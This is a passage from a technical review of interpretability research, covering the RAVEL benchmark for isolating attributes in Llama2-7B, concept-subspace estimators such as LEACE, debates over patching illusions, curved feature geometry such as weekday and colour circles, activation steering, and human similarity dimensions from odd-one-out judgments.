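| Neuron mask | single neurons, picked by their effect | 52.6 | 61.0 | 52.2 |
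| Multi-task neuron mask | the same, with a penalty for side effects | 63.8 | 59.9 | 53.7 |
| DAS | a subspace, learned by its effect | 51.3 | 73.0 | 56.5 |
| Multi-task DAS | the same, with a penalty for side effects | 89.8 | 57.1 | 60.1 |

Replacing the whole activation scored 40.5. The autoencoder and the adversarial probe both scored just under 49, no better overall than leaving the model alone would have. The comparison favours the masks and the two forms of DAS, because they train on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark tests for. The autoencoder learned from ordinary sentences, and a classifier picked out its relevant directions afterwards.

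The results also show that a probe can decode an attribute accurately even when patching a subspace found for that attribute usually leaves the model's answer unchanged. At layer 7, a linear probe identified the continent of unseen cities with 96 per cent accuracy. At layer 16, patching the subspace that the adversarial probe found for continent changed the model's answer only 21 per cent of the time.

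Results were much worse for colour and size, the attributes closest to the dimensions of a conceptual space, than for continent. For physical objects outside the training set, multi-task DAS changed the colour in only 19.8 per cent of cases and the size in 19.5 per cent, compared with 61.5 and 46.0 per cent for familiar objects with new wordings. Much of what it learned about colour was evidently specific to the objects it was trained on.

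### Why country and continent are hard to separate

Suppose a patch makes the model answer that Paris is in Japan. RAVEL then counts "Europe" as the right answer about Paris's continent, although anyone who believed Paris was in Japan would say "Asia". A city's country normally determines its continent, but not the reverse.

Whether a subspace can isolate a city's country from its continent depends on how the model stores them. By the time the model has read the word "Paris", it may have stored "France" and "Europe" separately, so that some subspace can change one without the other. Or a later layer may work out the continent from the country. Then no patch to the country at this point can leave the continent unchanged unless it also interferes with the later computation, and a low isolation score would be a correct finding about the model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a pair of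 attributes may not be fully separable in a given model.

Ordinary DAS changed the country 83.8 per cent of the time (its cause score), but its isolation score was only 30.1. Multi-task DAS raised isolation to 82.7 but lowered the cause score to 65.6. For continent, isolation rose from 67.3 to 92.1, while the cause score fell from 86.4 to 69.2. The subspaces that ordinary DAS found for other city attributes generally changed the continent and the time zone too. Time zone and continent partly overlap because labels such as "Asia/Shanghai" begin with the continent's name.

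The penalty removed most of these side effects, so Llama2-7B does not seem to derive the continent entirely from the country. Language and continent could also be separated, but country and language stayed entangled under all five supervised methods, as did latitude and longitude. The separation develops across layers, with the isolation score for country rising from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

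Separation may not always be desirable. Someone who edits a model's knowledge to put Paris in Japan would want the model to put Paris in Asia too. Benchmarks for knowledge editing, such as RippleEdits, account for these entailments between facts. RAVEL tests only whether an experimenter can change one attribute without changing the others.

### RAVEL in 2025 and 2026

RAVEL has since become a routine test for sparse autoencoders. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) runs it as part of SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. *AdaptiveK* (2025) claims that its own design separates attributes exceptionally well, but reports that some rivals score as high or higher when they use more than 1,000 active directions at a time. A new training penalty in *C²R* (2026) reduced feature absorption, in which the neuron for a broad category stays inactive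 when one for a narrower category is active. The RAVEL score stayed about the same, so reducing absorption alone does not seem to make attributes easier to change one at a time.

Researchers also still use it to compare ways of finding subspaces, now in newer models. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies multi-task DAS to the language attribute in Llama-3.1-8B and trains on five pairs about language for every pair about something else. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) tests only continent, country and language, and half of its test pairs are about the attribute that the patch should change. These different rules make the scores hard to compare with the original ones.

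### Containment and disentanglement

RAVEL needs a model that answers questions, and its scores do not measure how much information about an attribute remains outside the subspace. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) proposes four measures that need only linear probes. Retention and leakage measure containment, which is whether the information about a concept is in the subspace and nowhere else. Purity and interference measure disentanglement, which is whether the subspace is free of information about other concepts and whether that information remains after the subspace is removed.

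| Measure | What the probe predicts | Where it looks | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | the concept | inside the subspace | as accurate as with the whole activation |
| Leakage | the concept | outside the subspace | no more accurate than always naming the commonest class |
| Purity | another concept | inside the subspace | as many errors as from always naming the commonest class |
| Interference | another concept | outside the subspace | as few errors as with the whole activation |

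Naowarat and colleagues use one set of data to find the subspace, a second to train the probes and a third to test them, so a subspace that fits only the first set should do badly in the test.

They compared five ways of estimating a subspace. Two use classifiers. Multinomial logistic regression, for example, takes the directions that a linear classifier uses to tell the classes apart. The other three use differences in average activation between classes. One is LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023 for concept erasure. This means removing a concept, such as the sex of the person in a biography, from a network's activations so that a later classifier cannot use it.

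A two-neuron example shows why the choice of estimator matters. The average activation is (1, 1) for women and (−1, −1) for men. The first neuron has no noise and the second has some. A classifier can predict sex perfectly from the first neuron alone, but if we delete that neuron, a classifier can still predict sex from the second most of the time. The difference between the averages points along (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves only the difference between the two neurons' activations, which averages zero for both sexes, so a linear probe can't use it to tell them apart.

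LEACE uses the same idea after whitening the activations. If M is the whitening matrix and the columns of U are the directions along which the whitened activations vary with the labels, it projects onto the subspace with

$$P=M^{-1}UU^{\top}M$$

and erases the concept by applying I − P. The projection is usually oblique, so the part it removes need not be at right angles to the part it keeps. On the data used to fit it, LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can do better than guessing.

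### What the estimators find in BERT and HuBERT

The first test used BERT's activations on short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. The second used activations on speech recordings from layer 11 of HuBERT, a transformer trained on unlabelled speech. Its two concepts were the phone (one of 39 individual speech sounds) and the speaker's identity. Each concept in a pair served as the "other concept" for its partner. All values are percentages.

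| Subspace | Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in BERT | logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| | *best case* | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Phones in HuBERT | logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| | LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| | *best case* | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |
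| Speakers in HuBERT | logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| | LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| | *best case* | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

Both estimators found a gender subspace from which a probe could predict gender almost perfectly. A new probe was still 98.7 per cent accurate after the subspace found by logistic regression was removed. BERT therefore encodes gender in more than one subspace, and it is misleading to speak of "the" gender subspace. This matters for studies that measure angles between concepts, because another subspace for the same concept might lie at a different angle. Naowarat and colleagues list Park and colleagues' work on hierarchies among the studies that relied on estimators of this kind.

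Disentanglement can also hold in only one direction. Erasing the gender subspace that LEACE found hardly affected profession, but erasing the profession subspace it found raised the error for gender from 0.9 to 15.1 per cent. Gender takes up one dimension and profession many more, so the profession subspace has more room to include part of the gender subspace.

In HuBERT, LEACE had the best overall results. Its phone subspace held most of the information about phones and almost none about speakers, and erasing it left speakers as recognizable as before. Naowarat and colleagues count phones as contained, which is fair compared with the other estimators. But the leakage of 29.6 per cent is well above the 7.8 per cent expected from guessing, and LEACE's guarantee of zero leakage did not hold for new recordings. The same problem occurred with gender in a version of BERT fine-tuned to recognize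 professions, where LEACE's leakage was 68.5 per cent.

Speaker identity was harder to isolate. Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others, and every estimator had low retention and high leakage. When they estimated the subspace from the same speakers they trained the probes on, LEACE did nearly as well as possible. Its subspace had evidently captured what distinguished those 40 voices from one another, which was not enough to tell other voices apart.

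Estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers helped only partly. With 40 dimensions, retention was 60.9 per cent and leakage 39.7 per cent. With 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions, retention rose to 77.4 and leakage fell to 6.9, but purity fell from 89.0 to 30.2, which means the subspace also contained a lot of information about phones. The data has only 39 phones, all of which occur in every set, whereas a model may be given speech from any number of new speakers. The same difficulty probably affects cities, faces and other categories that we can only sample.

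These measures test what a probe can read, so they don't show whether HuBERT uses its phone subspace. RAVEL does test whether a model uses a subspace, but two papers question how much a successful patch can show.

### Patches that open an unused path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching a subspace can change the output in the expected way even if the model normally carries the information elsewhere. Its example is a network that copies a number x using three hidden neurons with the values (x, 0, x). The output is the third neuron's value plus twice the second's, so only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first neuron varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because its value is zero for every x.

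Now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that combines the disconnected neuron with the dormant one:

$$v=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,0,0)+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,1,0).$$

The activations (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1) differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced x. But the third neuron, which normally determines the output, still has the value 1. The change in x was read from the first neuron but reached the output through the second, which the network never uses.

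Makelov and colleagues applied DAS to GPT-2 on the sentences about Mary and John and found such a direction. It seemed to encode which name comes first, but it lay in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions should be common in the hidden neurons of the nonlinear layers between attention layers, where many directions have no effect on the layer's output. They think the same mechanism explains why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights that do not store it.

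In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing the part of a direction that has no effect on the output, patching along the rest and checking whether the effect remains. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third neuron, which is obviously the right one. The effective part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a correct answer.

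This calculation depends on leaving the effective part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales such parts to length 1, which they expect to make matters worse. In this example, rescaling improves the result: the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third neuron passes. The illusory direction also passes, because a network with a single output has only one effective direction. The example is too small to decide whether the test works, but it supports Wu and colleagues' more general point that a direction can be faithful to the computation and still have a large part with no effect.

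Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. Patches in its nonlinear layers switched the model's answer to the intended name at most 4.2 per cent of the time, although GPT-2 completes 91.6 per cent of the original sentences correctly. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much the patches narrowed the gap between the two names' scores, and that gap can narrow substantially without changing the answer.

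Neither side denies that a patch can work through a path that is normally inactive. A good cause score therefore shows that a subspace can control an answer, but more evidence is needed to show that the model ordinarily relies on it. Makelov and colleagues provide such evidence for the same task by finding a direction for name position in the residual stream and tracing its role in the known circuit. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, which is somewhat reassuring about RAVEL, since it patches there. But multi-task DAS searches up to 2,048 dimensions for whatever produces the desired answers, so its separation of country from continent would be more convincing with a similar check.

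### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS looks only for flat subspaces. A network might store an attribute in a more complicated way, and replacing the rotation with an invertible nonlinear map could allow for this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that unrestricted maps of this kind can match practically any network to any algorithm that solves the same task.

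The proof assumes, among other things, that the network gives every input its own activation and that, for any desired output, each layer has an activation that produces it. An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the question about Paris from the activation, looks up what the algorithm would answer if the country were Japan, and returns an activation that makes the network output "Japan". The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, but this doesn't show how the network answers questions about cities.

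Experiments suggest that training can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues used the Mary-and-John task and Pythia research language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps matched an algorithm for the task to randomly initialized models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. They also matched it to trained models too small to do the task. In the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of the model's training. Before then, their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

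The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences contained names not seen in training. RAVEL's use of unseen cities guards against this failure, and its restriction to linear subspaces rules out most lookup tables. There is still some reason to doubt linear maps, because in Pythia they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself.

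Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear, and see no principled way to choose a map otherwise. The RAVEL scores therefore depend on an assumption about geometry that the benchmark doesn't test. A low score for latitude and longitude could mean that Llama2-7B mixes them, or that it represents them separately in a way that no linear subspace can capture.

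## Dimensions that are curved rather than straight

The methods that RAVEL compares look for flat subspaces, but they don't determine how an attribute's values are arranged inside one. Ages could lie along a straight line from young to old, but hues could not, because going from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple leads back to red. The straight colour axis of the Conceptual VAE had to cut the circle of hues. Gärdenfors describes hue as a circle, with saturation as the distance from its centre. Curved dimensions are therefore compatible with conceptual spaces, but they count against the idea that a network stores every dimension as one straight direction.

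### Circles for days and months

Anyone can make a two-dimensional feature by putting two unrelated numbers side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature resists being split up again. They rotate and shift a feature so that it falls into two parts, a and b, and call it reducible if some rotation meets either of these conditions:

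- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The feature is a mixture of two groups of points that never overlap, and one group has fewer dimensions because b is constant there. Their example is breed of dog, if each breed has a direction of its own.

A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle are an example. On a circle of radius 1, y must be 0 when x is 1, but it can be 1 or −1 when x is 0, so the coordinates depend on each other. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, because the circle looks the same after any rotation. No straight line contains more than two of the circle's points. Real activations rarely fit the definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely a feature meets each condition, using the smallest mutual information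 between the parts over all rotations and the largest share of points inside a narrow band.

To find candidates, the researchers grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Three groups in GPT-2 each formed a circle, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score that combined the two measures. Mistral 7B also had circles for days of the week and months.

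Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give.

For the intervention, they trained a probe that maps the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle,

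$$\text{circle}(\alpha)=\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right),$$

where α numbers the days. They replaced the point for the day in the prompt with the ideal point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of both models, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points at other distances from the centre in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

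These experiments show that the models read the day from the circle, but they don't show that the models add three days by moving three steps around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it instead adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and later converts 14 into February.

Their evidence comes from patching the subspaces that carry the sum around layer 18, which they found with distributed alignment search. Copying the contents of these subspaces from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February", and copying them from the months question into an addition prompt tended to produce 14. Even when the model answered a months question wrongly, the patch recovered the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. They could reliably read the circle for the answer at the last token only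 from layers 22 to 25, after the addition. A circle may therefore hold the inputs and outputs of a computation that happens elsewhere.

### Distance along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, a natural question is what distances along it mean. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical answer. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They then make two assumptions. Each value z corresponds to one activation direction φ(z) of length 1, with no breaks or overlaps. And for values that are close together, the cosine between their directions depends only on the distance d between the values:

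$$\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z')=g\big(d(z,z')^2\big),\qquad g'(0)<0 .$$

The main result follows from the distance between two vectors of length 1, which is $\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$, where θ is the angle between them. When two points in the concept are a small distance d apart, the cosine is about $1+g'(0)d^2$, so their activations are about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ apart. Adding up many small steps shows that the length of any path along the curve is a fixed multiple of the length of the matching path through the concept. Straight-line distances need not keep this fixed ratio. For example, opposite points on a circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line but π apart along the circle.

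Modell and colleagues tested this on years in GPT-2 and on colours and dates in OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3, a model that turns whole texts into vectors. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but they were unevenly spaced, with more recent years further apart. The fit became nearly linear, with a correlation of 0.99, when Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year. On that scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. They chose this scale after finding that evenly spaced years did not fit, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. For dates, the ordinary calendar distance fitted with a correlation of 0.97.

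### Colour in models that have never seen it

Colour is a good test because psychologists and engineers have already mapped it. The standard map, CIELAB, has one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. The distance between two colours on this map roughly matches how different they look, and hue is the angle around the lightness axis. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues asked whether models trained only on text recover this layout. According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), linear probes and comparisons of distances showed that text-only models encode aspects of this layout.

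Later work examined the shape of colour representations. Modell and colleagues embedded sentences naming a colour and found that the embeddings formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel. They called the match between distances only "weakly plausible". They had removed pale and greyish colours and kept only the first few principal components, so the loop shows hue but not colour's other dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a fuller structure in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where colours lie on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface. Hue runs round the bowl, and lightness is the other dimension. When they moved activations between colours, the model's choice of colour name changed smoothly.

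*The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, cites several studies that found similar smooth colour surfaces in image models, organised by hue, saturation and lightness. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that hues in vision-language models form a closed loop with uneven spacing, where the hues people call "green" are unusually close together. The colour categories in language seem to have shaped this spacing.

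*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026), however, found only a weak match between distances in CIELAB and the similarities among colour descriptions in six open models, five of them text-only. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores lay between about 0 and 0.2. They peaked in early or middle layers and fell sharply towards the output. Agreement between languages was higher, at 0.15 to 0.7, so the models' shared layout reflects colour language more than colour perception.

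This does not rule out a colour surface, because a small one could exist inside activations whose overall similarities mostly reflect other things. Loyola and colleagues compared whole activations for descriptions such as "shark skin" and "garden's darkest night", which differ in much besides colour. Modell and colleagues used plain colour names in a fixed sentence and looked at a few dimensions. Colour classification reached 96.7 per cent accuracy in the layers with the best match, which is consistent with a small colour surface.

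### Why text produces circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observed that how often the names of two months appear together in text depends mainly on the time between the months. January and February, for example, appear together about as often as June and July. The researchers proved that this regularity is enough to arrange simple word vectors for the months in a circle.

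An invented example with four seasons shows why. Training adjusts word vectors so that their inner products match a score for how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Suppose the score is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Subtracting the average score of 1 leaves 1, 0 and −1. Four vectors with exactly these inner products are

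$$\text{winter}=(1,0),\quad \text{spring}=(0,1),\quad \text{summer}=(-1,0),\quad \text{autumn}=(0,-1),$$

which lie in order round a circle. With more words, the vectors also contain faster waves in further dimensions. These waves make the circle ripple, but they are weaker than the main one. A scale with two ends, such as historical years, produces an open curve instead.

Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrence scores for all pairs of months from statistics of the English Wikipedia, and the months (excluding "May", which has other meanings) still formed a circle in the right order. Other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are associated with certain times of year, and together they provide enough information to place the months. The proofs cover word vectors rather than transformers, although the predicted shapes closely matched those in a large language model. Karkada and colleagues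 suggest that the same principle could explain the wheel of hues, but they did not test colour.

### Steering along the curve

Goodfire argues that a dimension's shape matters for controlling a network, because a straight path between two points on a curve leaves the curve. The company produced the demonstrations itself, and the papers behind them come largely from its staff.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a curved dimension in a small network that predicts the next picture in a simulation of a car in a valley. An encoder turns each picture into an activation of 64 numbers, and these activations trace a curve as the car moves. The researchers averaged the activations for each stretch of the valley and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved an activation from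 one position to another in 20 steps, either along this curve or along a straight line. Along the curve, the predicted pictures showed the car driving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination.

The pictures are the best evidence here. Wurgaft and colleagues also report that the curve matches the network's "output distribution" over positions, but they calculate that distribution from the distances between the activation and the averages, so some of the agreement comes from the calculation itself.

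Their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B use the model's real output. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", grouped the layer-28 activations by the correct answer, and fitted a curve through the group averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities. The table shows how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve, and how far the outputs moved from that curve during steering.

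| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved the probability through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering along the straight path made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more probable than any one day.

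The geometry of a circle helps to explain this. If the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from Tuesday and 1.22 from Saturday, so it is only slightly closer to some days than to others. The point halfway along the shorter arc between Monday and Thursday is 0.45 from Tuesday and 2 from Saturday.

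### A ring or seven points

A fitted curve has points between the days, but the model may not use them. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this further in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

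They reproduced the shift with clock times, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then used sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day halfway towards that of a neighbouring day. This changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance along a time-of-day direction outside the plane of the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

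Activations from ordinary text did not fill the gaps between days either. In about 33,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the context shifted all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues removed this shared shift by replacing the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracting the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

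The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues observed seem to depend on steering at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. They acknowledge that this is only indirect evidence of separate states, since nobody fully understands what makes a network insensitive to small changes.

They also found that sentences expressing doubt between two days moved activations towards the centre of the ring rather than along it. A straight path across the ring might therefore resemble growing doubt about Monday followed by growing confidence in Thursday. If so, the path is less unnatural than the measure of straying suggests.

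These results concern a concept with only seven values. Gupta and colleagues left colour, which varies continuously, for future work. A model that has learned the word "turquoise" may use the space between blue and green to represent it.

### How sparse autoencoders split a curve

Sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to curves because they use only a few directions at once. Suppose one has 12 directions spaced evenly round the circle of hues and may use only one at a time. A hue halfway between two directions is 15 degrees from the nearest, so the reconstruction misses it by sin 15°, or 26 per cent of its length. With 24 directions the error is 13 per cent. The autoencoder can therefore reduce its error by giving each small stretch of hues its own direction, and someone who reads the directions one by one finds "teal" and "scarlet" but not the circle of hues they belong to. Modell and colleagues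 predicted this splitting in 2025.

Goodfire's post describes a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end through "car" to "wire" at the other. The autoencoder breaks this curve into 23 features, and none of their automatic labels mentions rhyme. The labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'", the word "correlation" and human evolutionary history.

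Bhalla and colleagues, also mostly at Goodfire, distinguish two ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. A small fixed group of directions can span the flat subspace that contains the whole curve, with the same group active for every point. Or many directions can each cover one part of the curve. In language models they found a mixture of the two, in which many redundant directions cover overlapping stretches. In artificial data made from known curves and surfaces, an autoencoder with 512 directions found compact groups when it used about four directions at a time. When it used many more at a time, individual directions became less specific.

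When an autoencoder splits a curve into several features, the combined features must still contain the curve's shape if the autoencoder reconstructs the activations well. Engels and colleagues found circles by grouping such features. Bhalla and colleagues propose grouping features by how often they are active together, because features on the same curve can have dissimilar directions. This method recovered the known shapes in their artificial data, but it is unreliable in language models because some features respond to several unrelated things.

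### Where straight directions are enough

A curve can still have a straight direction that measures it perfectly. Suppose a network stores a quantity z between 0 and 1 as the activation

$$\phi(z)=\big(\sqrt{1-z^2},\ z\big).$$

These points form a quarter of a circle, but their inner product with (0, 1) is exactly z. Ranking foods by sweetness or animals by size could work the same way even if the items lie on an arc. Modell and colleagues use this kind of example to show that a network needs more complicated curves only if later layers must read more complicated functions of z, such as its square. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can recover years or map coordinates from the waves in the word vectors, and that the error shrinks as the probe uses more waves.

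Changing a value is harder than reading it, but small changes cause only small errors. In the example, raising z from 0.6 to 0.8 by adding (0, 0.2) gives (0.8, 0.8) instead of the correct (0.6, 0.8). z still reads correctly as 0.8, but the activation is somewhat too long. Large steps along a strongly curved path cause larger errors, as they did with the car.

When steering completely replaces one concept with another, the path makes no difference. Straight and curved steering from Monday to Thursday start and end at the same points, so the comparisons by Wurgaft and colleagues concern only the points in between. An experimenter who wants to replace one weekday, language or sex with another can use the difference between two averages. This requires only two sets of examples, whereas fitting a curve requires examples along the whole range and knowledge of their order. Modell and colleagues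 say that their method, which starts from a guess about the right distances, does not scale to large numbers of features. Goodfire calls linear models "surprisingly powerful".

Much of the work on subspaces still applies to these circles. Engels and colleagues call their features linear in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace of few dimensions, so a method that finds or patches the whole plane can still handle a circle inside it. But no single direction can put the hues in order, because projecting the circle onto any direction in its plane gives pairs of different hues the same value.

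## Comparing model dimensions with human categories

Most concepts have no established map of human judgments like the one for colour, so researchers first have to work out how people organize them. They also have to decide what counts as a match between a model's dimensions and human categories.

If people and a model both sort animals into birds and mammals, they have the same categories. If both also treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and place the penguin closer to a duck than to a hummingbird, their categories have the same internal structure. The model and people have the same dimensions only if the same qualities, such as size or the ability to fly, produce those similarities. A model can have the same categories as people but a different internal structure within them. It could also reproduce every human similarity with different dimensions, because rotating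 the axes of a space doesn't change the distances between its points.

### Choosing the odd one out

The largest body of human data comes from the odd-one-out task that Dorszewski and colleagues used. People see unlabelled photographs of three of the 1,854 objects in the THINGS collection and pick the one least similar to the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. For example, people would probably pair a tomato with milk if the third object were a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food. They might pair the tomato with lipstick if the third object were a rock, because tomatoes and lipstick are both red.

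Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, introduced a method that works backwards from such choices to dimensions. They call it sparse positive similarity embedding, or SPoSE. It gives each object i a vector $x_i$ of numbers that are zero or positive, and it measures the similarity of two objects by the inner product of their vectors. The probability that someone pairs i with j, leaving k as the odd one out, is

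$$P(i,j)=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}.$$

One of the study's triplets consists of an abacus, a beetle and a bison. The values below are invented.

| Object | Animal | Wooden | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Beetle | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Bison | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The similarity of the beetle and the bison is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The abacus and the beetle are both small, so their similarity is 1. The abacus and the bison have nothing in common, so their similarity is 0. The exponentials of these similarities are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probability that people choose the abacus as the odd one out is 20.1/23.8, or 84 per cent. The probabilities for the bison and the beetle are 11 and 4 per cent.

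Nobody supplies the values or the names of the dimensions. The algorithm starts with random vectors and adjusts them to minimize

$$-\sum_{t}\log P(\text{pair chosen in triplet }t)\;+\;\lambda\sum_i\sum_f x_{if},$$

where f runs over the dimensions. The first term rewards correct predictions. The second charges for every positive value, so most values shrink to zero.

These restrictions matter because the choices alone cannot fix the axes. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged. The same problem prevented a network from separating size and brightness in unlabelled pictures of circles. But most rotations would make some values negative or spread each object over more dimensions. Zheng and colleagues reran the method 11 times from different starting points and obtained between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 of them had a correlation of at least 0.8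 with a dimension in any other run, so most of the dimensions are reproducible but roughly a fifth are not.

### The human dimensions

The 2019 study derived 49 dimensions from 1.45 million judgments. The full set contains 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people, according to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025). It yields 66 dimensions, which *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses as a standard for models. The number of dimensions depends partly on the method, because the penalty tends to merge similar dimensions.

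Researchers name a dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. Some names refer to categories, such as animals, food, clothes and furniture, and others to materials, such as metal and wood, or to appearance, such as redness. The set of 66 also includes a dimension for valuable things and one for weapons. Many of these are not quality dimensions in Gärdenfors's sense, since "animal" is closer to a concept than to a way in which things vary. A typical object had values above zero on 14 of the 49 dimensions.

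The 49 dimensions predicted people's choices 63.7 per cent of the time on 614 new triplets, each judged by at least 20 people. Because people disagree about many triplets, even a perfect model could not have exceeded 67.3 per cent.

The dimensions built from human choices predict typicality less evenly. Zheng and colleagues compared each object's vector with the average vector for its category and checked the result against published typicality ratings. The median correlation over nine categories was only 0.55, and it ranged from 0.69 for weapons to −0.14 for animals. Two sets of vectors derived from text did about as well, scoring 0.52 and 0.56.

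### Dimensions from a model's choices

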